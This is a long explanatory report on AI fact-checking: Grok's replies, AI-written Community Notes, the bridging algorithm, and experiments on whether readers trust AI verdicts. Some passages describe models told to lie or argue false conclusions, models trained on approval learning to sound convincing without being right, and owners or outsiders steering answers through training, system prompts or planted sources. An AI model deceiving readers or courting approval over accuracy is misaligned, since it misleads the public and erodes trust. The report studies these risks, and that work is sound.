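In December 2026, Facebook announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts whose authors hadn't labeled them. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that an author can make a post eligible again by adding the label or asking for a review. Repeated failures to label posts can lead to restrictions on the whole profile. People who fake war footage have little reason to label it, so the rule depends on Meta's detector. The rule also covers only disclosure, so an author could add the label but keep a false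 caption.

An AI label and an image search would therefore help with different cases:

| Case | Would an accurate AI label settle it? | Would an image search settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated airport video | Yes, since the post presented it as real footage | Probably not, if the video was new |
| Philadelphia crash presented as Karachi | No, the footage was real | Yes, if it found the earlier news footage |
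| National Guard photographs | It would refute only the claim that AI made them | It would weaken the Afghanistan story but not prove the location |
| Altered state dinner photograph | Only if somebody had used AI to alter it | Yes, if it found the Getty original |

### Saying "not yet known"

Sometimes none of these methods gives a result in time. The feature should then tell users what reporters have confirmed, what is still unknown about the picture or video, and when it last searched. For the Philadelphia video, it could have answered, "News outlets confirm strikes in Pakistan. We have not found a source showing where this video was filmed." Grok instead told the user that the video probably showed the strikes, then warned that "caution is needed".

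After answering "Not yet known", the feature should also search again, because evidence can appear quickly. Wack and Warren studied posts that people had asked Grok about and that received a Community Note. They found that contributors had written the first note before the first question in 45.5% of cases, and that the median note came half an hour after the question. Unrated notes are often wrong, so the feature shouldn't repeat them as fact, but it could check whether their links identify the original picture.

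## Letting users rate an explanation before it is shown

Grok's public replies appear before anyone has checked them, while contributors must approve a Community Note before it is shown. The rating form labels AI-generated notes, but they must meet the same standard as other notes.

Raters can call a note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". Depending on the ratings, X displays the note, rejects it or leaves it as "Needs More Ratings". Most notes keep that last status permanently.

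### How the bridging algorithm works

If X simply averaged the ratings, whichever political side turned up in larger numbers would decide which notes appeared. The bridging algorithm instead tries to separate a note's general appeal from its appeal to one side. It counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

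*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains the terms:

- *μ* is the overall mean, a baseline for how readily raters in general mark notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater intercept, which is higher for people who tend to be generous.
- *i*ₙ is the note intercept, the helpfulness that remains after the formula has allowed for the raters' generosity and viewpoints.
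- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction if both are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm calculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so X doesn't need to know anyone's politics. The main division it finds closely resembles the one between left and right. To appear under a post, a note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum margin of helpful over unhelpful ratings.

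The following made-up notes have the same average rating. In this example, the baseline is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and rater factors are −1 on the left and +1 on the right.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 40 of 50 | 80 of 80 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 40 of 50 | 0 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note factor | 0 | −0.5 |
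| Note intercept | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Displayed? | Yes | No |

Note B has a high average only because most of its raters were on the left. The formula attributes their approval to their viewpoint, which leaves an intercept of 0.2. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes zero on the viewpoint scale as the neutral midpoint between two camps. The intercept shows, in effect, how well the note would do with a rater at that midpoint, regardless of how many people from each camp rated it.

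A note can qualify even if one side likes it more than the other. In this simplified version, a note that every left-leaning rater found helpful would need the approval of only 40% of right-leaning raters.

The real calculation also penalises large values, and it penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors. When either could explain a note's ratings, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute them to viewpoint. As a result, an extra "Helpful" rating can even lower a note's intercept if it comes from the side that already likes the note.

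The penalty can also keep a good note below the 0.40 threshold just because few people have rated it. If a note has *k* ratings and would reach an intercept of *r* with unlimited ratings, its actual intercept is about *rk* / (*k* + *λ*), where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. It therefore reaches 0.40 only if *r* is at least 0.40 × (1 + *λ*/*k*). If *λ* were 5, for example, *r* would have to be at least 0.60 for a note with 10 ratings, but only 0.42 for one with 100.

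Raters also have a reason to consider how others will vote. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that people who marked a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the algorithm later classifies it as not helpful. This discourages careless approval but might also discourage people from supporting a sound note they expect others to reject.

### How raters judged AI notes

Li and Bakker's trial shows how contributors respond to AI notes in practice. The researchers compared their system's 1,614 notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. They had 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors, whom they grouped by rater factor. The table shows the average share of "Helpful" ratings per note:

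| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

The AI notes did better with all three groups, but their lead among right-leaning raters is less secure. When the researchers adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI notes' advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Extra approval from the left and centre is less useful when a note needs support from both sides.

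Some contributors rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which gives 21,978 direct comparisons. Contributors gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

Raters could also give reasons for their ratings. They were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than in human ones. When they criticised a note, they called it argumentative or biased 15.4% of the time if an AI had written it and 22.3% of the time if a human had. They called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often. Raters seem to have approved of the AI notes for their better sourcing and more neutral tone, rather than for having fewer mistakes.

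The AI's lead was largest on health claims, conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated content.

### Why X displayed fewer of Li and Bakker's AI notes

Despite the better ratings, X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap mainly to timing. Their system could access a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note.

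Earlier notes are visible to raters for longer and get a more prominent position. The human notes collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes, and the algorithm's penalty then pulled the AI notes' scores down further. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink when the notes have had similar exposure, and it does:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
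|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| AI and human notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The AI notes catch up with the other notes but don't do better. The last comparison covers only 405 notes, too few to reliably detect a moderate difference in either direction. The AI notes' clearest advantage is that, in the full sample, raters rejected 1.12% of them, compared with 4.13% of the other notes.

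The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. But both averages are far below the 0.40 needed to pass, so the number of notes that passed did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Why R Street found the opposite

In R Street's seven-month study, X displayed 18.0% of the 31,464 AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. The AI notes also took less work from raters, with 304 ratings for every displayed note, compared with 908 for human notes.

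The studies probably differ mainly in which human notes they counted. Li and Bakker used human notes on posts that many users had already flagged. R Street compared AI notes, which also come from flagged posts, with human notes on any post, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. Notes on obscure posts get few ratings, which would help explain why the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample were displayed twice as often as those in R Street's.

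Of the human notes in R Street's total, 17.6% say that a post is not misleading, and X's rules don't allow such notes to be shown on posts. Excluding them raises the share of human notes displayed to about 11%, so they explain only a small part of the gap.

The AI notes also came from different sources. Li and Bakker tested one system, while R Street counted notes from 24 accounts. X lets successful accounts write more notes, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* gives the rule as of June 2026. X subtracts an account's rejected notes from its displayed notes and divides the result by its total number of notes. An account that scores 10% can write 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can write 500. A rule like this gives the accounts that raters like best a larger share of all AI notes.

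Li and Bakker's matched comparisons are better evidence on whether an AI can write as good a note as a person on the same post, and they suggest a rough tie. R Street's figures are more useful for judging what AI writers add when a platform picks out doubtful posts for them and restricts the weaker accounts.

AI writers add a lot of notes on X. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after X admitted the first AI writer. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had proposed notes only from AI writers, and 30% had them only from people. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, put the AI share of displayed notes at about 23% in early February. By May, eight AI accounts were writing half of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

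Readers still have to wait for the ratings, whereas Grok usually replies within a few minutes. R Street found that the median time from writing to a decision was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. One in ten took about 45 hours or more. These figures leave out notes that never got a decision.

### Too few ratings

Over the seven months R Street studied, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to be displayed, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* reports that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than that. AI writers can produce more notes, but those notes compete for the same volunteers' attention.

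R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes were held up only by a lack of ratings. It calculates that if people had rated them all, X would have displayed another 6,193 notes, roughly double the actual number. This assumes that the neglected notes were as good as those that had already received a decision, of which X displayed 88.8%.

That is probably much too optimistic. People may leave a note unrated because they see no use for it. Even among Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings, X displayed only 29.4%. R Street excluded notes that the algorithm blocked for one-sided support, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large.

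R Street recommends showing raters notes from writers with good records first. It also suggests adding AI raters that represent different political viewpoints, whose ratings would count less than those of human raters. AI raters could work through the backlog quickly, but the main reason to wait for ratings is so that people can check the note. If one model wrote notes and a similar model rated them, both might miss the same error.

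X has tried to use fewer ratings instead. Its own AI note writer, the Community Writer, predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note and skips most of the others. After it submits a note, it checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, it produced 52% of all displayed notes while using 22% of the ratings.

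This spares volunteers a lot of wasted work. But a model sometimes withdraws a note before enough people have rated it for the algorithm to reach a decision. Some of those notes might have received better ratings later, particularly if the first few raters all came from one side.

### Subjects on which raters don't agree

More ratings don't help if the two sides disagree. In June 2026, a rumour spread on X that a batch of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* traces the rumour to a delay in the Associated Press's automated results. The feed updated one group of candidates, including the incumbent, Karen Bass, a minute before it updated Pratt's group, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Over the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870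 votes and Bass gained 12,850.

The evidence against the rumour was unusually good. The county had published the results, and the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles reviewed the official records and said the claim was false. Contributors proposed 60 notes on 29 posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes, including some by AI writers, correctly rejected the rumour, but X displayed none of them.

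DiResta found that the notes had received plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed. She argues that when one political side is committed to a rumour, it can effectively veto the correction. The algorithm can't distinguish this from one side spotting a real flaw in the note, because both produce the same pattern of ratings.

Eight of the 60 notes falsely argued that the rumour was true, and the requirement for agreement kept those off the posts too. Under a simple majority vote, X might have displayed the accurate notes, but on a post with a different audience it could just as easily have displayed the false ones.

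Grok's instant answers were more useful in the end. Its first answers described the result as anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. Once corrections were available online, its answers described the rumour as false. People who asked after that could get the right answer, but no correction appeared under the post for people who didn't ask.

DiResta describes another case from October 2026, when her own AI note writer submitted a note addressing a false claim that James Talarico, a candidate in the midterms, had been admitted to a mental institution. She uses the case to illustrate the same difficulty of getting raters to agree on facts, and warns that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may never appear.

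Other evidence suggests that notes on politics are less likely to be displayed, but that some still are. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on political subjects and 13.2% of those on war and conflict, compared with 18.0% of AI notes overall. It displayed only 5.7% of human notes on politics. But "politics" includes many claims that neither side cares much about, so the average may hide failures on the most divisive ones. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes the journalist Will Oremus, who concluded shortly before the midterms that Community Notes was failing to address most election falsehoods, even with AI writers.

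X's quota rule could discourage developers from addressing election rumours, even when the evidence is clear. If an AI writer's note gets many ratings but raters don't agree on it, the note still counts towards the account's total and lowers the account's score. A developer who wants to write more notes therefore has a reason to focus on scams and fake pictures instead.

A platform could loosen the rule for subjects like this, for example by accepting a note that quotes an official record even if one side dislikes the note. Someone would then have to decide which records count as official and which subjects qualify. X adopted the bridging algorithm largely to avoid giving anyone that power.

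### Helpful notes and true notes

The formula assumes that people who usually disagree are unlikely to approve the same false note. It has no term for truth, but this approach often seems to work. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* cites a study by Allen and colleagues of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. Accuracy may be lower on other subjects, because vaccines, though divisive, have a large scientific literature that note writers can cite.

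A note can also be helpful without checking a fact. Meta replaced its American fact-checking programme with its own version of Community Notes, and the 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote under the new system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that the amateur contributors behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. A platform that counts displayed notes may therefore overestimate how many false claims it has corrected.

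Sound notes can fail because they are incomplete. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to complain that the note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or criticise its sources. This puts careful writers at a disadvantage, because if the evidence settles only part of a claim, an honest note has to leave the rest open, and raters may prefer one that sounds more conclusive.

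AI writers could learn to exploit raters' preferences. X trained one of the Community Writer's models on what contributors had found helpful, and a second model predicts whether raters will like each draft. Training a model on approval can teach it to sound convincing without being right, as happened with Mahadevan's small model.

Ratings won't reveal a mistake that both sides believe. For posts with pictures or video, the Community Writer makes such mistakes less likely with a separate check, in which a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages that the draft cites. If the draft says that a picture is old, the cited page must show the same picture. For other claims, a platform could have people with relevant knowledge check a random sample of displayed notes.

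### Letting people improve an AI draft

In February 2026, X began testing Collaborative Notes. When a contributor requests a note on a post, the request also prompts an AI to draft one, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. Other contributors can rate the draft or suggest changes, and the AI can then revise it.

The system uses the ratings and comments to write a new version, then assesses whether that version is a meaningful improvement. It doesn't accept every suggestion. Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) adds that if the note changes, people who suggested edits can see whether the AI used their suggestion and why. At launch, only requests from Top Writers about posts in English produced a draft.

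The Los Angeles rumour shows how revision can help. The first collaborative note on the original viral post said that the results showed a batch with no new votes for Pratt. News sites had briefly displayed those figures, so the AI had confirmed that the screenshot was real without checking what it meant. DiResta reports that a later version of the note was accurate. Raters never agreed on the inaccurate version, so it didn't appear under the post.

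*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of collaborative notes had reached "Helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Collaborative notes did worse on every topic, though the gap was smaller for fitness, science and technology.

This doesn't mean that human suggestions made the drafts worse, because most collaborative notes had too few ratings to have a realistic chance of being displayed, however good they were. A note effectively needs ten ratings, and the median collaborative note had only five raters, even counting everyone who rated any version. The median was 12 for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human notes. Many collaborative notes were probably on posts that interested few contributors, since 76.5% of the posts with one had no other proposed note.

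Revising a note may also worsen the shortage of ratings, because the number of people rating a note fell sharply from one version to the next.

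## Whether readers believe the explanations

A correct explanation helps only if readers take it seriously, but their trust also makes a wrong one more damaging. Researchers study readers' responses mostly with survey experiments, in which people judge real headlines with and without an AI's verdict. These experiments measure three outcomes.

The simplest outcome is belief in a particular claim. A second outcome is discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. Someone who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 30 points. If a feature made that person suspicious of everything, the figures might fall to 50% and 20%. Belief in false headlines would be lower, but discernment would still be 30 points. The last outcome is willingness to share, which can differ from belief because people sometimes share a post without thinking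 about whether it is true.

Warning labels from professional fact-checkers provide a benchmark for AI explanations. Glauser describes a study of more than 14,000 Americans in which labels on false headlines reduced belief in them by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%, compared with no labels. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels reduced sharing by more than 16%.

### How a mostly accurate checker can fail

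DeVerna and three colleagues found no such benefit from an AI in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in the journal PNAS in 2024. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true, and asked some whether they believed each one and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment, some could click to reveal it, and some saw a fact-check written by a person.

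The AI part of the experiment ran in March 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web. The table shows its verdicts and how they changed belief among people who had to see them:

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
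| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |

Discernment was 4.5 points lower with ChatGPT's assessments than without them, a difference small enough to be chance. Six of the 40 headlines account for about 3.5 of those points. ChatGPT judged four true headlines false, which lowered average belief across the 20 true headlines by about 2.6 points. It was unsure about two false headlines, which raised average belief across the 20 false ones by about 0.9. The other 34 headlines, including all 21 that ChatGPT judged correctly, made little difference.

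A checker with a much better record could fail in the same way. Suppose it judges 40 headlines, half of them true, and is right about 30. Each right verdict moves belief 4 points in the right direction, and each wrong one moves it 12 points in the wrong direction. Both groups of verdicts move belief by a total of 120 points, so they cancel out and discernment doesn't change. A wrong verdict in this example does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so by the same rule as for deciding when to answer, the checker has to be right more than 75% of the time to improve discernment.

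The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 points for sharing. Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, which people became more willing to believe and share. But the human checks differed from ChatGPT's in more than who wrote them. They were always right, began with a clear verdict and told readers whether the publisher was trustworthy, while ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true headlines. The result is therefore better evidence for clearly confirming true posts, which Community Notes can't do, than for using humans instead of AI.

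### Better chatbots and larger effects

Later experiments found that AI verdicts do change people's minds. Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks from language models on 1,592 American adults. Beliefs shifted towards the verdicts about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which people questioned a live chatbot. The researchers built two versions from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and gave both web search. One could search only left-leaning outlets and had instructions to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing counterpart. Each of the 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, before and after asking a chatbot about each one. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose one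 in the second.

The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the version, the experiment and whether the headline was true. Average trust changed as follows:

| Headlines | Experiment | After a right verdict | After a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | First | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True | Second | +1.09 | −1.02 |
| False | First | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False | Second | −0.85 | +0.27 |

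For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it, so a chatbot only had to be right slightly more than half the time to help. Based on the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that confirmed 85% of true headlines and rejected the rest would raise average trust in them by about 0.65 points. Calling a true headline false also shifted readers' trust at least twice as much as calling a false one true. This is another reason to require more evidence before calling a post false, although the chatbots made few mistakes, and the headlines they got wrong may have been unusual.

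He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their results differ from DeVerna's in 2024. Their chatbot had web search and instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people could talk to the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot. The first reason probably matters a lot, because DeVerna's chatbot was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and so couldn't do much to confirm them.

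However, the newer experiment probably overstates the effect. Everyone rated each headline twice, and no comparison group gave a second rating without using a chatbot. Some people may have changed their rating because they had thought about the headline for longer or guessed what the researchers expected. The chatbots also had instructions to cite fact-checking sites where possible, and the false headlines came from such sites. They would probably be wrong more often about a new rumour.

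### Readers also follow wrong verdicts

In *When AI Fact-Checking Goes Wrong* (translated title), Yan and Tan (2026) measured how closely people follow an AI. They showed 450 Chinese internet users four health stories from the social network Weibo, on subjects such as misshapen strawberries and radiation from Bluetooth earphones. After each story, participants read a fact-check by DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The researchers had told DeepSeek to argue for the wrong conclusion on one true story and one false one.

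The share of stories that people judged correctly rose from 49.8% to 82.3% after they read a correct fact-check from DeepSeek, and fell from 51.8% to 20.8% after they read a wrong one. Because half of the verdicts were wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People also became more willing to share stories that DeepSeek rated true (up 1.0 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to share those it rated false (down 1.3 points).

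These results don't show that people would believe any explanation they were given. The topics were technical, the wrong fact-checks were as long and detailed as the right ones, and participants couldn't look anything up. But many people who ask a chatbot about a health claim know no more than these participants did, and they may not look anything up either.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in longer conversations. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to the version promoting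 the conspiracy rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI.

When participants wrote mock social media posts afterwards, the conversations against the conspiracy had a large positive effect on what they wrote, but the conversations for it had little effect. A wrong explanation may therefore mislead many readers without leading them to spread the claim, though Yan and Tan's participants became more willing to share false stories that DeepSeek endorsed.

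Costello and colleagues also found two ways to limit the harm. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversation, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. That instruction can stop intentional deception, but it can't prevent unintentional errors, which are the more likely problem in an explanation feature.

### When a warning about AI strengthens its verdict

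The obvious way to reduce over-trust is to remind readers that an AI wrote the answer and may be wrong. Yan and Tan tested four versions of this reminder. It appeared either in highlighted text at the end of the fact-check or in faint grey at the bottom of the page. The wording was either a general request to check the content carefully or a fuller warning about bias and hallucinations (plausible but made-up statements), with advice to compare other sources.

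People who saw the highlighted label judged 50.3% of the stories correctly, compared with 52.8% for people who saw the grey one. The fuller wording made no difference to overall accuracy.

The labels had their clearest effects when DeepSeek called a story false. If the story was actually true, the highlighted label lowered its perceived accuracy by a further 0.58 points on a ten-point scale, and the fuller wording lowered it by 0.46. The fuller wording also lowered belief by 0.39 points when DeepSeek correctly called a story false. The labels made people more suspicious of the news, rather than more careful about the AI's verdict as the researchers had hoped.

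Yan and Tan suggest that a prominent warning may make the AI seem professional and well supervised, though they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that any warning next to the word "false" makes people more cautious in general. Every participant saw some version of the label, so the experiment can't show whether having one is better than having none. It does suggest that a platform shouldn't rely on a disclaimer to protect people who write true posts from false alarms.

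### Distrust of particular chatbots

David Rand, one of Renault's co-authors, reports that Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok for fact-checks on X, while Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity. In the survey experiment, when people knew which chatbot had written the fact-check, their responses to Grok split along party lines but their responses to Perplexity didn't. Rand sees a risk that people in different parties will rely on different AI fact-checkers.

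He and colleagues found a similar pattern when people could choose a chatbot. The left-wing one attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-wing one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. Once people were using a chatbot, its politics mattered little, and even a politically opposed one shifted trust in both true and false headlines. The main exception was that true headlines favouring the other side gained less trust when the chatbot confirming them also seemed to be on that side.

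The two studies are compatible if readers react more strongly to a famous brand than to a slant they have to work out for themselves. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study had no history, and participants learned about them only from a list of news outlets, whereas many people already have an opinion of Grok and of Elon Musk.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of reputation directly. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

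Without this message, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With it, agreement fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. People who had read the message still engaged with ChatGPT, writing longer replies and arguing more. Accusations of bias can therefore make a feature considerably less persuasive even if its answers stay the same, although most of the persuasive effect remained here.

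People who distrust professional fact-checkers may even respond more to corrections from an AI without a well-known brand. Hegemann, in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated feed in September 2025. The feed included 12 posts with misleading statements by Donald Trump, some of which had a correction attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI. Corrections attributed to AI reduced engagement (likes, shares and comments) by 2.3 percentage points, those attributed to other users by 2.1, and those attributed to fact-checkers by 1.0, which wasn't statistically significant. Hegemann had expected the AI corrections to reduce engagement the least.

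Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, compared ChatGPT's ratings with political bias labels from the news service Ground News in an experiment with 1,000 people. ChatGPT's ratings made people in all political groups more willing to share headlines, whereas the Ground News labels made conservatives less willing. But the researchers didn't sort the headlines into true and false, so greater willingness to share may not have been an improvement.

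### Whether sources, wording and stated uncertainty help

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Greta Warren, Irina Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people claims to assess, along with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents it had used. Some also saw a written explanation. In every version, participants most often named the documents as useful, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate.

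In this experiment, participants could open the documents on the same page. Greta Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people clicked on ordinary source links only 22% to 28% of the time. A platform would therefore probably do better to show the relevant passage next to the verdict than to add links.

Evidence can also help people notice mistakes. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, a study summarised in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers that came with sources or inconsistent explanations. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations that opened the steps of the analysis in a small window made correct claims about data seem more accurate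 and incorrect ones less accurate. The benefit may be smaller for posts, because judging a news source is harder than following a calculation.

Getting people to rely less on an AI doesn't necessarily help them choose which answers to rely on. The same review describes a test of three methods that all reduced over-reliance in at least some cases but generally didn't improve those choices. In some versions, people became more confident after a bad choice.

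A detailed answer persuades people more than a bare verdict. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation in which an AI answered each person's own claim lowered their confidence in it more than just stating that the claim was wrong did. Tailoring the argument to the person's values worked no better than tailoring the information. This suits an explanation feature, because the post provides the information but doesn't reveal the reader's values. However, a detailed explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

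Telling readers that the AI was unsure had mixed effects. In DeVerna's 2024 study, people found false headlines more believable when ChatGPT was unsure, and became 9.77 points more willing to share them. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots began uncertain answers with the label "Unverifiable". Trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 points in the first experiment and 0.66 in the second. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in the first but rose by 0.19 in the second.

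The wording may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT's unsure answers often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support for the headline. "Unverifiable" sounds more like a warning. An answer that names exactly what is missing, like the one suggested earlier for the Philadelphia video, might avoid both problems, but none of these experiments tested it.

### What changes in a live feed

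Most of these participants had to read the verdict, and they answered questions about the headline immediately afterwards. People scrolling through a feed can ignore an explanation, and some would never see it. Hegemann's simulated feed came closer to normal use, and the labels had small effects there. Across all three kinds of label, engagement with false posts fell by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, a relative drop of about 3%. The drop was small partly because comments pointing out that Trump was wrong also counted as engagement.

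Field tests of a different method also found small effects. Glauser describes advertisements on Facebook and Twitter that reminded people to think about accuracy before sharing. Among users who had shared misinformation before, the advertisements reduced such sharing by 2.6% on Facebook and by up to 6.3% on Twitter. These reminders didn't address any particular claim, so a specific correction might do better. Even so, the reductions of about a quarter found in surveys may not carry over to a real network.

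When participants in DeVerna's study could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment, about half opened it for most headlines and the others opened it for only a few. For false headlines that ChatGPT correctly rejected, belief was 29 points higher among people who opened the assessment than among those who didn't. The assessment probably didn't cause this difference. People may have opened it when they already believed the headline, then disregarded the answer. An on-demand feature has the same problem, because people who ask "is this true?" may have already decided.

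Survey experiments also tend to use equal numbers of true and false headlines, and discernment gives the two groups equal weight however many posts each contains. In the earlier made-up example, automatic checking flagged 90% of false posts and 5% of true ones. If each flag lowered trust in a post by one point, average trust would fall by 0.9 points for false posts and 0.05 points for true ones, a large gain in discernment. But the flags would lower trust in 490,000 true posts and only 180,000 false ones.

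A single session can't show what happens after months of use. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI lowered belief in false claims but didn't build lasting skill at telling true from false, so people may need the feature again for the next claim. People whose posts are corrected may not learn much either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in the misleading posts they published afterwards.

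## Who controls what the feature says

People often follow an AI's verdict even when it is wrong, so anyone who can change an explanation feature's answers can change what its users believe. The company that runs the feature can change the answers through the model's training, its system prompt and the sources it searches. Outsiders can influence them by publishing material for the model to find.

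### How to steer an answer

Training shapes the answers before anyone asks a question. In one common method, described by State of Digital Publishing, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the kind they ranked highest. If those people were told to treat criticism of the owner as unhelpful, the model would learn to avoid it, and nothing in its system prompt would show this.

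The system prompt is easier to change. The company's software adds it to every question, so one new sentence can affect all the answers as soon as it goes live.

A company can also keep the same model but change where it looks for evidence. He and his colleagues made their left-wing and right-wing chatbots from the same model, partly by giving them different news outlets to search. In July 2025, the AI researcher Simon Willison discovered that Grok was checking Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

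Mantzarlis also found in March 2026 that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which its owner, Musk, has disparaged. Musk's company has a rival to Wikipedia, Grokipedia, for which Grok revised Wikipedia articles. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia often copied Wikipedia almost entirely and was error-prone where it differed. If Grok searched Grokipedia first when checking posts, one company would control both the verdict and the evidence for it.

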